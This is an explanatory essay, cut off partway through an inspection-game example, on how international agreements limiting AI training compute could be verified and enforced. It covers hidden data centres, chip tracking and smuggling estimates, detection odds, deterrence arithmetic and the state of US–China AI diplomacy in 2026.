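# Enforcing AI development agreements when hidden violations are hard to detect

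## What it means to enforce an AI agreement that cannot be fully checked

An international agreement on AI development would limit how powerful an AI system a state or any company on its territory may build. Researchers have drafted several such agreements since 2025, mostly because they fear that systems far more capable than people could escape human control. The great powers have signed none of them. The drafts work mainly by rationing computing power, because the most capable systems need thousands of specialised chips that only a handful of firms can make.

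A state could sign an AI agreement, then secretly keep some chips and use them to continue prohibited AI development. This would be a hidden violation, a breach that the state conceals and denies. An agreement has weak verification if its checks leave a substantial chance of missing a serious violation, accusing an innocent state, or both. When verification is weak, the other parties can wait for proof, which may come too late or never, or they can turn to enforcement on suspicion. This means taking harmful measures against a state because a violation seems likely but is unproven. These measures range from sanctions and supply cut-offs to sabotage and military strikes.

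### A building with too much cooling

Suppose two rival states, A and B, have signed an agreement that bans large AI training runs and requires each side to declare its data centres. Some months later, A's analysts notice a building in B that B did not declare. It covers about 2,000 square metres, has a row of cooling towers that would suit a much bigger building, and seems to draw 10 megawatts day and night. An informant who may not be reliable reports a delivery of AI chips. B replies that the building belongs to a cryptocurrency miner.

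The building could hold about 10,000 H100-equivalents, based on figures in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states might find and control AI chips. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and the unit is used to compare clusters built from different chips. But the study also lists cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills among the sites with a steady electrical load as large as the building's, so B's story could be true.

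Whether the building matters depends on what the agreement forbids. In a training run, computers feed a model very large amounts of data and adjust its internal numbers until its output improves. Developers measure a run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. A compute threshold is a limit on AI training, stated in FLOP or number of chips.

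Proposed limits on training runs differ by a factor of a thousand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has the lowest, with a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitoring of those above 10^22. Koopmanschap and Barten compare it with three other proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of how long the building in B would take to reach each ban's threshold if each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 calculations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated peak.

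| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above | Time to reach the ban with 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | about 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none listed | about 1 month |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 8 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 8 years |

A violator could therefore use the same building to break one version of the agreement over a long weekend, but it would be nearly useless for breaking another. Scher and colleagues choose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms and data keep letting developers do more with the same amount of computing. Their ban starts a little below the scale of existing models such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which they estimate took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP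 to train. The drawback of a low limit is that a violator needs less hardware to break it, and less hardware is easier to hide.

### From a suspicious building to a penalty, and back

To catch a violator, A's government has to do four separate jobs, and it can fail at any of them.

*Monitoring* gives A the satellite picture, the estimate of power use and the informant's story. A can gather some of this without B's permission. In arms control, satellites, intercepted signals and similar monitoring are called national technical means. But inspectors at declared sites need B to let them in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules. Somebody in A still has to decide how much confidence is enough.

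That decision is part of *judging the evidence*, and here it involves several questions. Is the building a data centre at all? Does it hold AI chips? Have those chips carried out a forbidden training run, or have they been running an existing model for customers, which the draft treaty would allow? Did B's government know? Cooling towers help answer only the first two questions, at best. A compute threshold is harder to check than a limit on missiles because it caps a total that builds up inside the machines over days or months. A could correctly identify every chip in the building and still be wrong about the training run. The missing declaration would itself be a breach, but a dishonest company or a careless official could also be responsible for it.

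A party enforcing an AI agreement can make two kinds of error. It can see evidence of a violation that didn't happen (a false alarm), or its monitoring can fail to reveal a real violation in time (a missed violation). However careful the party is, requiring stronger evidence before it acts reduces the harm from false alarms but leaves more real violations unanswered.

*Responding* covers a wide range of actions. A can privately ask B for an explanation. It can demand a challenge inspection, conducted at short notice at a site that another party finds suspicious, whether or not the site was on the declared list. It can also impose sanctions, stop the sale of chips, sabotage the site's power supply or bomb the site. Mild responses also produce evidence, and an inspection might settle the matter quickly, whereas severe responses may destroy the evidence.

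Enforcement also includes *ending the response*. B needs to know what would make the sanctions stop. If it did cheat, the answer is fairly clear: shut down the project, give up the chips and accept inspectors. If it did not cheat, it has no secret project to give up. It can open the one building, but A may then wonder about the next one, and B cannot easily show that nothing is hidden anywhere in a large country. If sanctions would continue whatever B did, they would give it no reason to comply. This is why the study of coercion pays so much attention to assurance, a credible promise that a state will not be punished if it complies.

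### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, an American strategist, addressed the gap between detecting a violation and responding to it in *After Detection—What?* (1961). American, British and Soviet negotiators were then arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests, and Iklé thought this left out half of the problem. He argued that a government tempted to cheat fears the other side's response more than detection itself. If it expects little response, good detection will not deter it. The parties to an agreement therefore need to be politically and militarily able to respond to violations, as well as technically able to detect them.

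Suppose, for illustration, that B expects a 90 per cent chance that A will discover a secret project, but only a 10 per cent chance that A will then impose a serious penalty. B's risk of a serious penalty is 9 per cent. Perfect monitoring would raise that risk only to 10 per cent, while doubling the chance that A penalises a project it discovers would raise it to 18 per cent.

A might not respond to evidence of a violation, for ordinary reasons. The evidence may rest on sources that A's intelligence agencies do not want to reveal. Allies may not believe it, or may prefer to keep trading with B. A's leaders may have staked their reputation on the agreement and not want to announce that it has failed. These obstacles are all greater when the evidence is ambiguous, because doubt about the facts gives anyone reluctant to act a respectable reason to wait.

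Iklé's point applies most directly to deterrence, which means discouraging a state from starting something. According to a U.S. Naval Institute essay (1964), deterrence requires a presumed capability to act against the opponent in certain circumstances, the opponent's understanding that this capability exists or might exist, and the opponent's resulting decision that it would lose more than it could gain by taking the step. B forms these beliefs and makes this decision before buying any chips.

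By the time A is looking at satellite pictures, deterrence may already have failed. If A now threatens sanctions unless B closes the building, it is attempting compellence, the use of threats or pressure to make a state do or stop something. The economist Thomas Schelling, who coined the word, thought compellence was usually harder than deterrence. A deterred state does nothing, so nobody can tell whether it was ever tempted, while a compelled state has to change course in public and under pressure. If B closed the building, it would also have to abandon its denial, and it would look guilty even if it were innocent.

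Prevention, unlike deterrence and compellence, does not depend on B's choices. If A cuts off the chips that B would need, or destroys the building in a preventive strike (an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have), the project stops or slows down whatever B's leaders think. But A needs much more precise knowledge for this. It must locate a site to bomb it, whereas a threat can deter secret projects in places that A has never heard of. Some measures can serve more than one purpose. A halt in chip sales is compellence if A offers to resume them on stated terms, and prevention if A means to keep the chips away for good. B may not believe what A says about which it intends.

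### Acting without proof

Discussions of treaty enforcement often assume that the violation is known. A state may announce that it will no longer keep to the agreed limit, or inspectors may find forbidden equipment and publish their findings. The other parties then do not have to argue about what happened, only about what they are willing to do in response, including who will pay for sanctions and whether the violation is worth a war.

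When states enforce an agreement on suspicion, they still have that whole argument, and they also have to argue with the accused state about the facts. Unlike sanctions for proved violations, sanctions on suspicion also fall on some states that only looked like violators, and every state that signs has to consider that it could be one of them. The main objection in principle is that a state might gain little from keeping its promise if it can be punished even when it complies.

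The case in favour is that if enforcement requires proof, a potential violator knows it only has to hide well enough to stay short of proof. With AI, waiting could also do more harm than it usually does. By the arithmetic above, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass the lowest proposed limit in about three days, so a six-month investigation would still be under way long after the run had finished. How much this matters depends on whether a single run just above the limit would be dangerous. At 10^24 FLOP it probably would not be, since models trained with about that much compute are already in public use. A long secret programme, with many runs and improving methods, is a more plausible threat, but it would also give A more time to investigate and more traces to find.

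Research on AI agreements has focused mostly on monitoring. Scher and Thiergart set enforcement outside the scope of their report. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at the detection of a violation, and leave to others what should trigger a response and what response would deter. This division of labour is reasonable, since a violation must be detected before anyone can respond to it. But a reader could study much of the careful work on chip tracking and inspections without learning what A should do about the building. Some proposals do address the response. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides for sanctions and, if needed, the disruption of forbidden projects. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal, starts from the response, with states deterring each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage projects that pursue it.

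### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

The United States and China, which any such agreement would have to include, are a long way from agreeing on a compute threshold. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Neither commitment limits what anyone may build. The incident channel was still not operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). It was also unclear what would count as an incident or who would staff the channel on each side.

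After Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This understanding covers the use of AI in war, not its development, but it has an extreme form of the weakness Iklé complained of. It appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Without a text or monitoring, it is hard to see what violation either side could accuse the other of.

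The US and Chinese governments set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Few people expect the talks to produce a treaty soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Trump has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

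Washington would need its control over chip access to enforce an agreement, but it is already using that control to compete with China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Because the United States already withholds its best chips, it has less left to withhold as a penalty. It could offer to sell them again as a reward for compliance, but China would have to believe the offer and want the chips. Bessent has said that Chinese buyers are ordering few of the chips they can still get, as China tries to build its own.

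David Sacks, the investor whom Trump brought into the White House in 2025 to advise on AI and cryptocurrency, claims that the United States can neither trust China to keep an AI agreement nor verify that it does. Hardly anybody proposes to rely on trust, but whether compliance can be verified is disputed. Scher and Thiergart think that governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, given strong political will and some participation by the monitored states, though they say that most of the methods they examine still need years of research. Whether an agreement could be enforced now therefore depends largely on how large a project could escape the checks that are already possible.

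## How large a hidden AI project could grow before it was found

The building in state B holds 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is close to the smallest site outsiders can expect to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors would detect most sites of that size if nobody tried to hide them, and far fewer of the smaller ones. If a state tried to hide a site, they think monitors could not rule out one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

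These limits concern size, but detection also depends on time. Suppose A's monitoring has a 10 per cent chance of exposing a certain kind of secret site in any given month, whatever happened in the months before. A would then have about a 1 per cent chance of finding the site within three days, 27 per cent within three months, 72 per cent within a year and 98 per cent within three years. Monitoring that would very likely expose a three-year programme would therefore be close to useless against a three-day training run. The 10 per cent is invented, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate such a rate. They grade each method by whether it works at a given size. But anyone who calls an agreement verifiable should be able to say how large a violation they mean and how soon monitors would find it.

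### What monitors can see from outside

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten methods by what they require of the suspected state. Some are national technical means, such as satellites, which don't need that state's approval. Others do need its approval, and the rest depend on rules about advanced hardware. A state with a secret site will probably refuse approval (innocent states may refuse too), so the search usually has to start with satellites.

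Analysts recognise data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers to remove it. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is unusual. Data centres with 1,000 H100-equivalents more often use air-cooled chillers, which hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have. With 100 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like ordinary air conditioning.

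Electricity records have the same weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An intelligence agency could check those above 10 megawatts one by one, but checking all those above 0.1 megawatts would be much harder. In both cases, the agency would also have to rule out factories and other businesses that run day and night, and it would need help from local utilities to see the records. Intercepted signals add little, because the distinctive traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be near the site, so an agency could use them to help confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

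The evidence for the 10,000-chip figure is thin, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. It comes from a single open analysis, in which Joshua Clymer built a classifier to find data centres in satellite images. The classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Because the sample had no sites between roughly 3 and 10 megawatts, the real limit could be several thousand chips lower. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than the public knows about. But the 10,000 figure assumes that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten say the effect of concealment is very uncertain, so their range of 10,000 to 100,000 chips is closer to a judgement than a measurement.

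Even if satellites get no better or worse at detecting sites, the amount of computing that fits below their detection limit will grow, because the limit is on power and heat, and chips are getting more efficient. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site filled with chips two years newer than the H100 would hold the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s, with no more cooling towers than if it were filled with H100s.

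### How much training fits into the time available

A cluster of 10,000 H100s, each running at 40 per cent of its rated peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, performs about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day, or 3.5 × 10^25 in 100 days. That is 35 times the threshold for the ban in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but about a thirtieth of the highest proposed limit, 10^27 FLOP.

The table repeats the calculation for other sizes. The visibility column assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

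| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Visibility from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | nothing distinctive | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | hard to tell from other commercial buildings | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | mostly detectable | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | detectable | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

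With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, monitors have almost no chance of catching a run in progress. A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents, which satellites would probably miss, could break the limit in a month. Monitors would have to find the chips or the building before the machines were switched on, because an investigation prompted by a jump in electricity use would already be late. They do have some time, since a violator must first acquire, ship and install the chips, and each step can leave traces.

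A limit of 10^27 FLOP is far easier to check, because a violator would need about 80,000 H100-equivalents to reach it within a year. That is not far below the 100,000 that Koopmanschap and Barten think would be difficult to conceal. But such an agreement permits training runs a thousand times larger than the draft treaty does.

Some proposals also limit how fast a cluster may calculate, which is closer to what a satellite can help to check. Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters above 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 10,000 H100s at their rated peak. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher. These two limits are at the bottom and top of the range in which Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a concealed site. Scher and colleagues want monitoring to begin at 16 H100s. Clusters that small can't be seen from outside, so their treaty would have to rely on honest declarations, records of chip sales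 and informants to find them.

Crossing the lowest limit once would probably do little harm, so monitors mainly need to find a longer programme before it produces something dangerous. Nobody knows how much computing that takes, but better algorithms will probably reduce the amount. Suppose, for illustration, that the requirement shrinks by a factor of three each year. A project that now needs 10,000 H100-equivalents for a month would need about 1,100 after two years and about 120 after four. A project that once needed a building with cooling towers would then have no visible signature, while the monitors' equipment stayed the same. The parties could lower the threshold to keep up, but they would then be banning projects that are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten add that developers are learning to train models across sites linked by slower connections. A project could then be much larger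 than any one of its buildings.

### Chips that nobody can place

Monitors who cannot find the buildings can try to account for the chips. This looks feasible for new chips because only a few companies can make them or the equipment they require. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that states could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site, or halt production if they could not. If that worked, states would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

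That first search would be large. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks the AI industry, have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They attribute another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these and leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

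A million chips would fill a hundred buildings like the one in B, so the bound is not very reassuring. It also assumes that the known owners are honest. If B's government were the violator, it could use chips owned by B's companies, which would count as traced. A chip's owner may also be known even if its location is not. Epoch AI's catalogue of individual data centres, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15 per cent of the chips.

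Smuggling offers some evidence of how many chips can get past even a determined government's controls. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's. The overall estimate draws on two separate ones, one based on chips that left legitimate supply chains (median about 530,000) and one based on the Chinese resale market (median about 700,000).

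Most of the uncertainty comes from undiscovered cases. Indictments and press investigations allege that smugglers diverted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, though most of these allegations have not yet been proved in court. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling is detected, and it used a range of 10 to 80 per cent. Its central guess of about 25 per cent draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

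Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 could be in China, or there could be another explanation, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none. Inspectors counting chips under an AI agreement would probably find many discrepancies like this, where they knew roughly how many chips were missing but not where to look for them.

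The smuggling figures do not show that China has a giant secret cluster. Reporters found dozens of dealers, many of them selling in small lots, and the buyers may be using the chips openly, since selling them is legal in China. The figures could also overstate or understate how many chips a secret project could obtain under an AI agreement. If China signed one, it would be promising to help track chips, which it has not done for American export controls, so smuggling might be harder. But the Chinese dealers were fairly easy to find because they wanted customers, and a government supplying its own secret project would not need to advertise.

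Discovery also tends to come late. Investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can often reconstruct earlier shipments, but that does not recover the chips. In the largest case so far, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Officials had been suspicious enough to put a hold on shipments to the intermediary long before the indictment made the allegations public.

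### Research leaves fewer traces than data centres

An agreement that limited only computing power would weaken as researchers found ways to do more with less of it. The draft treaty therefore also restricts some AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that governments could use to check such restrictions. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, as they are for limits on training, but even a tiny data centre can matter for research.

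Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of these innovations with less than eight H100-equivalents of computing power. Eight H100s draw roughly 10 kilowatts, a thousandth of the load of the building in B. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

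However, researchers also have to test promising ideas at larger scale, because many that succeed on a few chips fail in a large model. Monitors have a better chance of noticing these larger tests. A violator might also want to use a large declared cluster for the final training run. Inspectors could then review the training code for methods that were unknown when the agreement began. This check would catch secret research brought to a monitored cluster, but not a project that did both its research and its final run at hidden sites.

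Researchers may be easier to watch than their experiments. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. He guesses that a legal ban would cut total research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. A ban would deter companies and academics who fear prosecution much more than researchers working on a project their own government had ordered.

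AI systems may soon do most of this research. Scher expects that governments could then monitor those systems more closely than they can monitor people, with fewer legal and moral objections. But Scher also expects that a secret project would need only chips, so it would no longer have to recruit scarce experts, who might talk or whose disappearance from public life colleagues might notice. Scher remains unsure how easily governments could verify a research ban.

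### What the more hopeful studies require

Two groups of researchers reached more optimistic conclusions in 2025. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, find that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, and include rapid progress in algorithms and efficient training across many small sites. Baker, Kulp and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between them, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

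Both groups attach demanding conditions. Harack and colleagues say AI computing will remain largely unverifiable unless states have the political will to install special verification hardware in data centres and jointly run a neutral data centre that can check computations without exposing secrets. Baker and colleagues expect violators to be able to get round the technical layers until these have been substantially researched and tested. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

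Baker and colleagues set out to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months. By the conversion above, 3,000 H100-equivalents running for three months would perform a little under 10^25 FLOP. Their optimism therefore applies to limits at roughly that level or higher, and gives less support to a ban at 10^24 FLOP.

Much of the optimism also concerns sites that monitors already know about, where measurement can be quite effective. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that the strongest attempt to hide a training run escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, and needed 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result. At that rate, a three-day run would take nearly six days. A violator therefore has reason to prefer a site where nobody is measuring.

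Baker and colleagues make the same point more generally. A violator will choose the route on which it is least likely to be caught, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part. If monitors had a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation at a declared site and a 40 per cent chance at a hidden one, a violator would choose the hidden site and face a 40 per cent chance of being caught. Improving the checks at declared sites to 99 per cent would not change that. Adding independent ways of finding hidden sites would help much more. Three methods with a 40 per cent chance each would together give 78 per cent, but the combined chance would be lower if they shared a weakness, as they might against a well-guarded project.

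Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspicious sites as supplementary ways to find hidden clusters, because a violator could evade them. They put more weight on tracking chips from manufacture to destruction, though they admit that chips already in circulation would be a challenge. They also doubt that any fixed limit on computing can hold indefinitely as chips multiply and algorithms improve. Verification would give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

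They also rely on people as a source. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254, and these lists probably leave out the workers who built and maintained the data centres. If each of 300 insiders had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of exposing a secret project in a given year, by choice or by accident, there would be a 78 per cent chance that at least one did. A government could lower that chance by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely. It could also need fewer staff as AI systems take over the work. With 30 insiders, the chance would be 14 per cent.

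## How much punishment is needed when detection is unlikely

A government with poor monitoring can still threaten a harsher penalty. If A has only a small chance of catching a secret project in B, a large enough punishment might make the project a bad bet all the same. Economists have reasoned about crime in this way since the 1960s, and the arithmetic is short. Let p be the chance that A catches and punishes B, F the penalty, and G what B gains if it gets away with the violation. Cheating does not pay if

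pF > (1 − p)G

To deter a violation, the expected penalty has to be larger than the expected gain. If the chance of detection is 50 per cent, the penalty has to be larger than the gain from an undetected violation. At 10 per cent it has to be more than nine times that gain, and at 1 per cent more than 99 times.

The table uses the earlier example, in which monitoring has a 10 per cent chance each month of exposing a secret site, and assumes that A always punishes any violation it finds.

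| Length of the violation | Chance that A finds it | Smallest penalty that deters, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1% | nearly 100 |
| 3 months | 27% | 2.7 |
| 1 year | 72% | 0.4 |
| 3 years | 98% | 0.02 |

On these numbers, A could easily deter a long programme but would find it almost impossible to deter a three-day training run. But p is the probability that a violation is both discovered and punished, and Iklé thought governments were weakest at punishing. If A acted on only one discovery in ten, B would run a 7 per cent risk of punishment over a year, and the penalty would have to be about 13 times the gain to deter B.

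### What the rule takes for granted

A can rely on severe penalties only if several other things are true. B's leaders have to know the odds and weigh them in roughly this way. A penalty of the necessary size has to exist, and A has to be willing to impose it. The higher penalty must not lead B to hide its project better, or A to watch less carefully. B also has to believe that complying will keep it safe, which false alarms put in doubt.

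Setting the penalty is hard because nobody has a good estimate of the odds of detection. If A has a 27 per cent chance of exposing B's project but B's leaders think it is 1 per cent, a penalty of three times the gain won't deter them, though it probably would if they knew the real odds. A could correct their estimate by revealing what it can see, but then B would know what to hide.

Harsher penalties also give B a reason to spend more on hiding. If A doubled the penalty and B responded with precautions that halved its risk of being caught, the expected penalty would stay the same. And if the penalty for a small violation would already ruin B, A can't threaten anything worse for a large one. Once B has hidden 1,000 chips and expects the same sanctions for hiding 100,000, only the greater risk of being caught gives it a reason not to hide more.

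### An agreement without inspections

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, replace the single gamble with a relationship that continues. In their model, A and B bargain over disputed issues period after period. B can secretly invest in arms, and A can respond with sanctions, an arms build-up of its own or war. Suppose B admits no inspectors, so that A has only its own intelligence to go on. An agreement is then possible only if

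d[L + t(1 − L)]S ≥ −k + dL(W − V)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| d | discount factor: how much a unit of value in the next period is worth today | 0.95 |
| L | chance that one period of investment succeeds in arming B | 0.1 |
| t | chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded | to be worked out |
| S | surplus from the deal: the costs of arming or conflict that the two sides avoid by keeping it | 1 |
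| k | cost to B of investing for one period | 0.1 |
| W | value of the future to B once it is armed | W − V is the gain from arming |
| V | value of the future to B if A catches it and the deal collapses | |

S is also the most A can offer B as a reward for complying, because A would be better off with no deal than giving more. B loses the reward if its investment succeeds (chance L), because the new weapons then become known, or if the investment fails and A detects it (chance t(1 − L)). The left side of the condition is therefore B's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain from being armed, minus the cost of the investment.

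With a gain (W − V) of 6, the right side comes to 0.47. The left side reaches that level when t is about 0.44, so A needs a 44 per cent chance of detecting the attempt in each period. A gain of 4 would require 22 per cent, and a gain of 10 would require 88 per cent. Above a gain of about 11, even certain detection would not deter B. A learns of the investment only after it has had one chance to succeed, and if the gain is large enough, B will give up the agreement for that 10 per cent chance.

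The figure of 11 depends on the numbers in the example, especially L. When detection is certain, the condition reduces to W − V ≤ (S + k/d)/L. If arming succeeded half the time within one period, the highest gain that A could deter would fall to about 2. If each period were a tenth as long, with L and k at 0.01 and d at 0.995, that gain would rise to about 100, because A could react ten times as fast. Coe and Vaynman assume short periods and conclude that good enough monitoring can support a deal no matter how great the temptation, as long as it does not also expose secrets that help A in a conflict. Their model leaves out false alarms.

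In an AI agreement, if a single three-day run could deliver the prize, L would be close to 1 for any realistic response time, and detection would hardly help. If the prize took three years of experiments, L would be small in any one month.

The same condition shows how much a harsher punishment would help. Suppose A could take an extra amount x from B after catching it, without losing anything itself. V would fall by x, so S and W − V would both rise by x, and the balance would shift in favour of compliance by d × t(1 − L) × x. If there is no chance of detection, this shift is zero however large x is. With a gain of 6 and a 10 per cent chance of detection, x would have to be about 3.4, on top of the reward of 1 that B already stood to lose. In this model, harsher punishment can therefore make up for poor detection, as long as there is some chance of detection and A has a way to impose the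 extra punishment.

### If the prize is lasting dominance

In the example, the issues that A and B are dividing are worth 1 in each period, or 20 in total after discounting. If B expected to get nearly all of this by arming, and 5 if A punished it, its gain would be about 15, which is too large for even certain detection to deter.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a widespread belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would give whoever controlled it a "decisive strategic advantage". AGI here means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

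If the belief is right, W is higher and late detection is useless, because nobody could punish a state that already dominated them. The 72 per cent chance of finding a secret site within a year would then matter only if B needed at least a year to finish.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead in AI would give a state control over its rivals. AI may improve gradually, so that no single step gives its owner control over a rival who is only slightly behind. A long lead would be hard to keep, because a well-resourced state can steal a leading company's models, and catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier. A very rapid burst of progress could produce a long lead, but they think it would also raise the risk that nobody stayed in control. They model the dispute as a simple game in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side. Those who favour racing give a state that races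 alone 4, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give it 3, so a state confident of its rival's restraint gains nothing by cheating. They intend the numbers only as a ranking, but if the ranking is right, even a small expected penalty would make restraint the better choice for that state.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the belief for the sake of argument, but they think that a race to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) would risk war between the great powers, loss of control of the AI, and the end of democracy in the country that won. A rational state would therefore cheat only if it expected its rival to cheat. They call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for being left behind. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the argument works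 only with the values given here.) On these payoffs, a state should keep to the agreement if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, it would need to be more than 50 per cent sure. Katzke and Futerman infer that verification could be far from perfect and that enforcement might hardly be necessary.

This works only if the leaders on both sides think winning would be nearly as bad as losing. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which US leaders don't. They believe the United States has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build one if the United States doesn't. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so they build. An agreement would have to reduce the 20 per cent to below 10 to change their decision, and one with weak verification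 might not.

Deterrence depends on what B's leaders believe, whether or not they are right. Outsiders can't be sure what those beliefs are, so it would be risky to design an agreement that held only if nobody expected to dominate. Despite their doubts about dominance, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think enforcement would have to be very strong and perhaps respond to quite small violations. They also find few concrete proposals for such enforcement.

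### When the inspecting side adjusts too

The calculations so far treat A's chance of catching B as fixed, like the chance of rain. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who thought he was alone until he found a footprint. Inspectors and intelligence agencies decide how hard to search, and they tend to search less when they expect to find nothing.

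Inspection games are models in which both sides make choices. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces them to the study of arms control in the 1960s. In the following example, a check always catches a violation.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A checks | A −1, B 0 | A −1, B −6 |
| A does not check | A 0, B 0 | A −5, B +4 |

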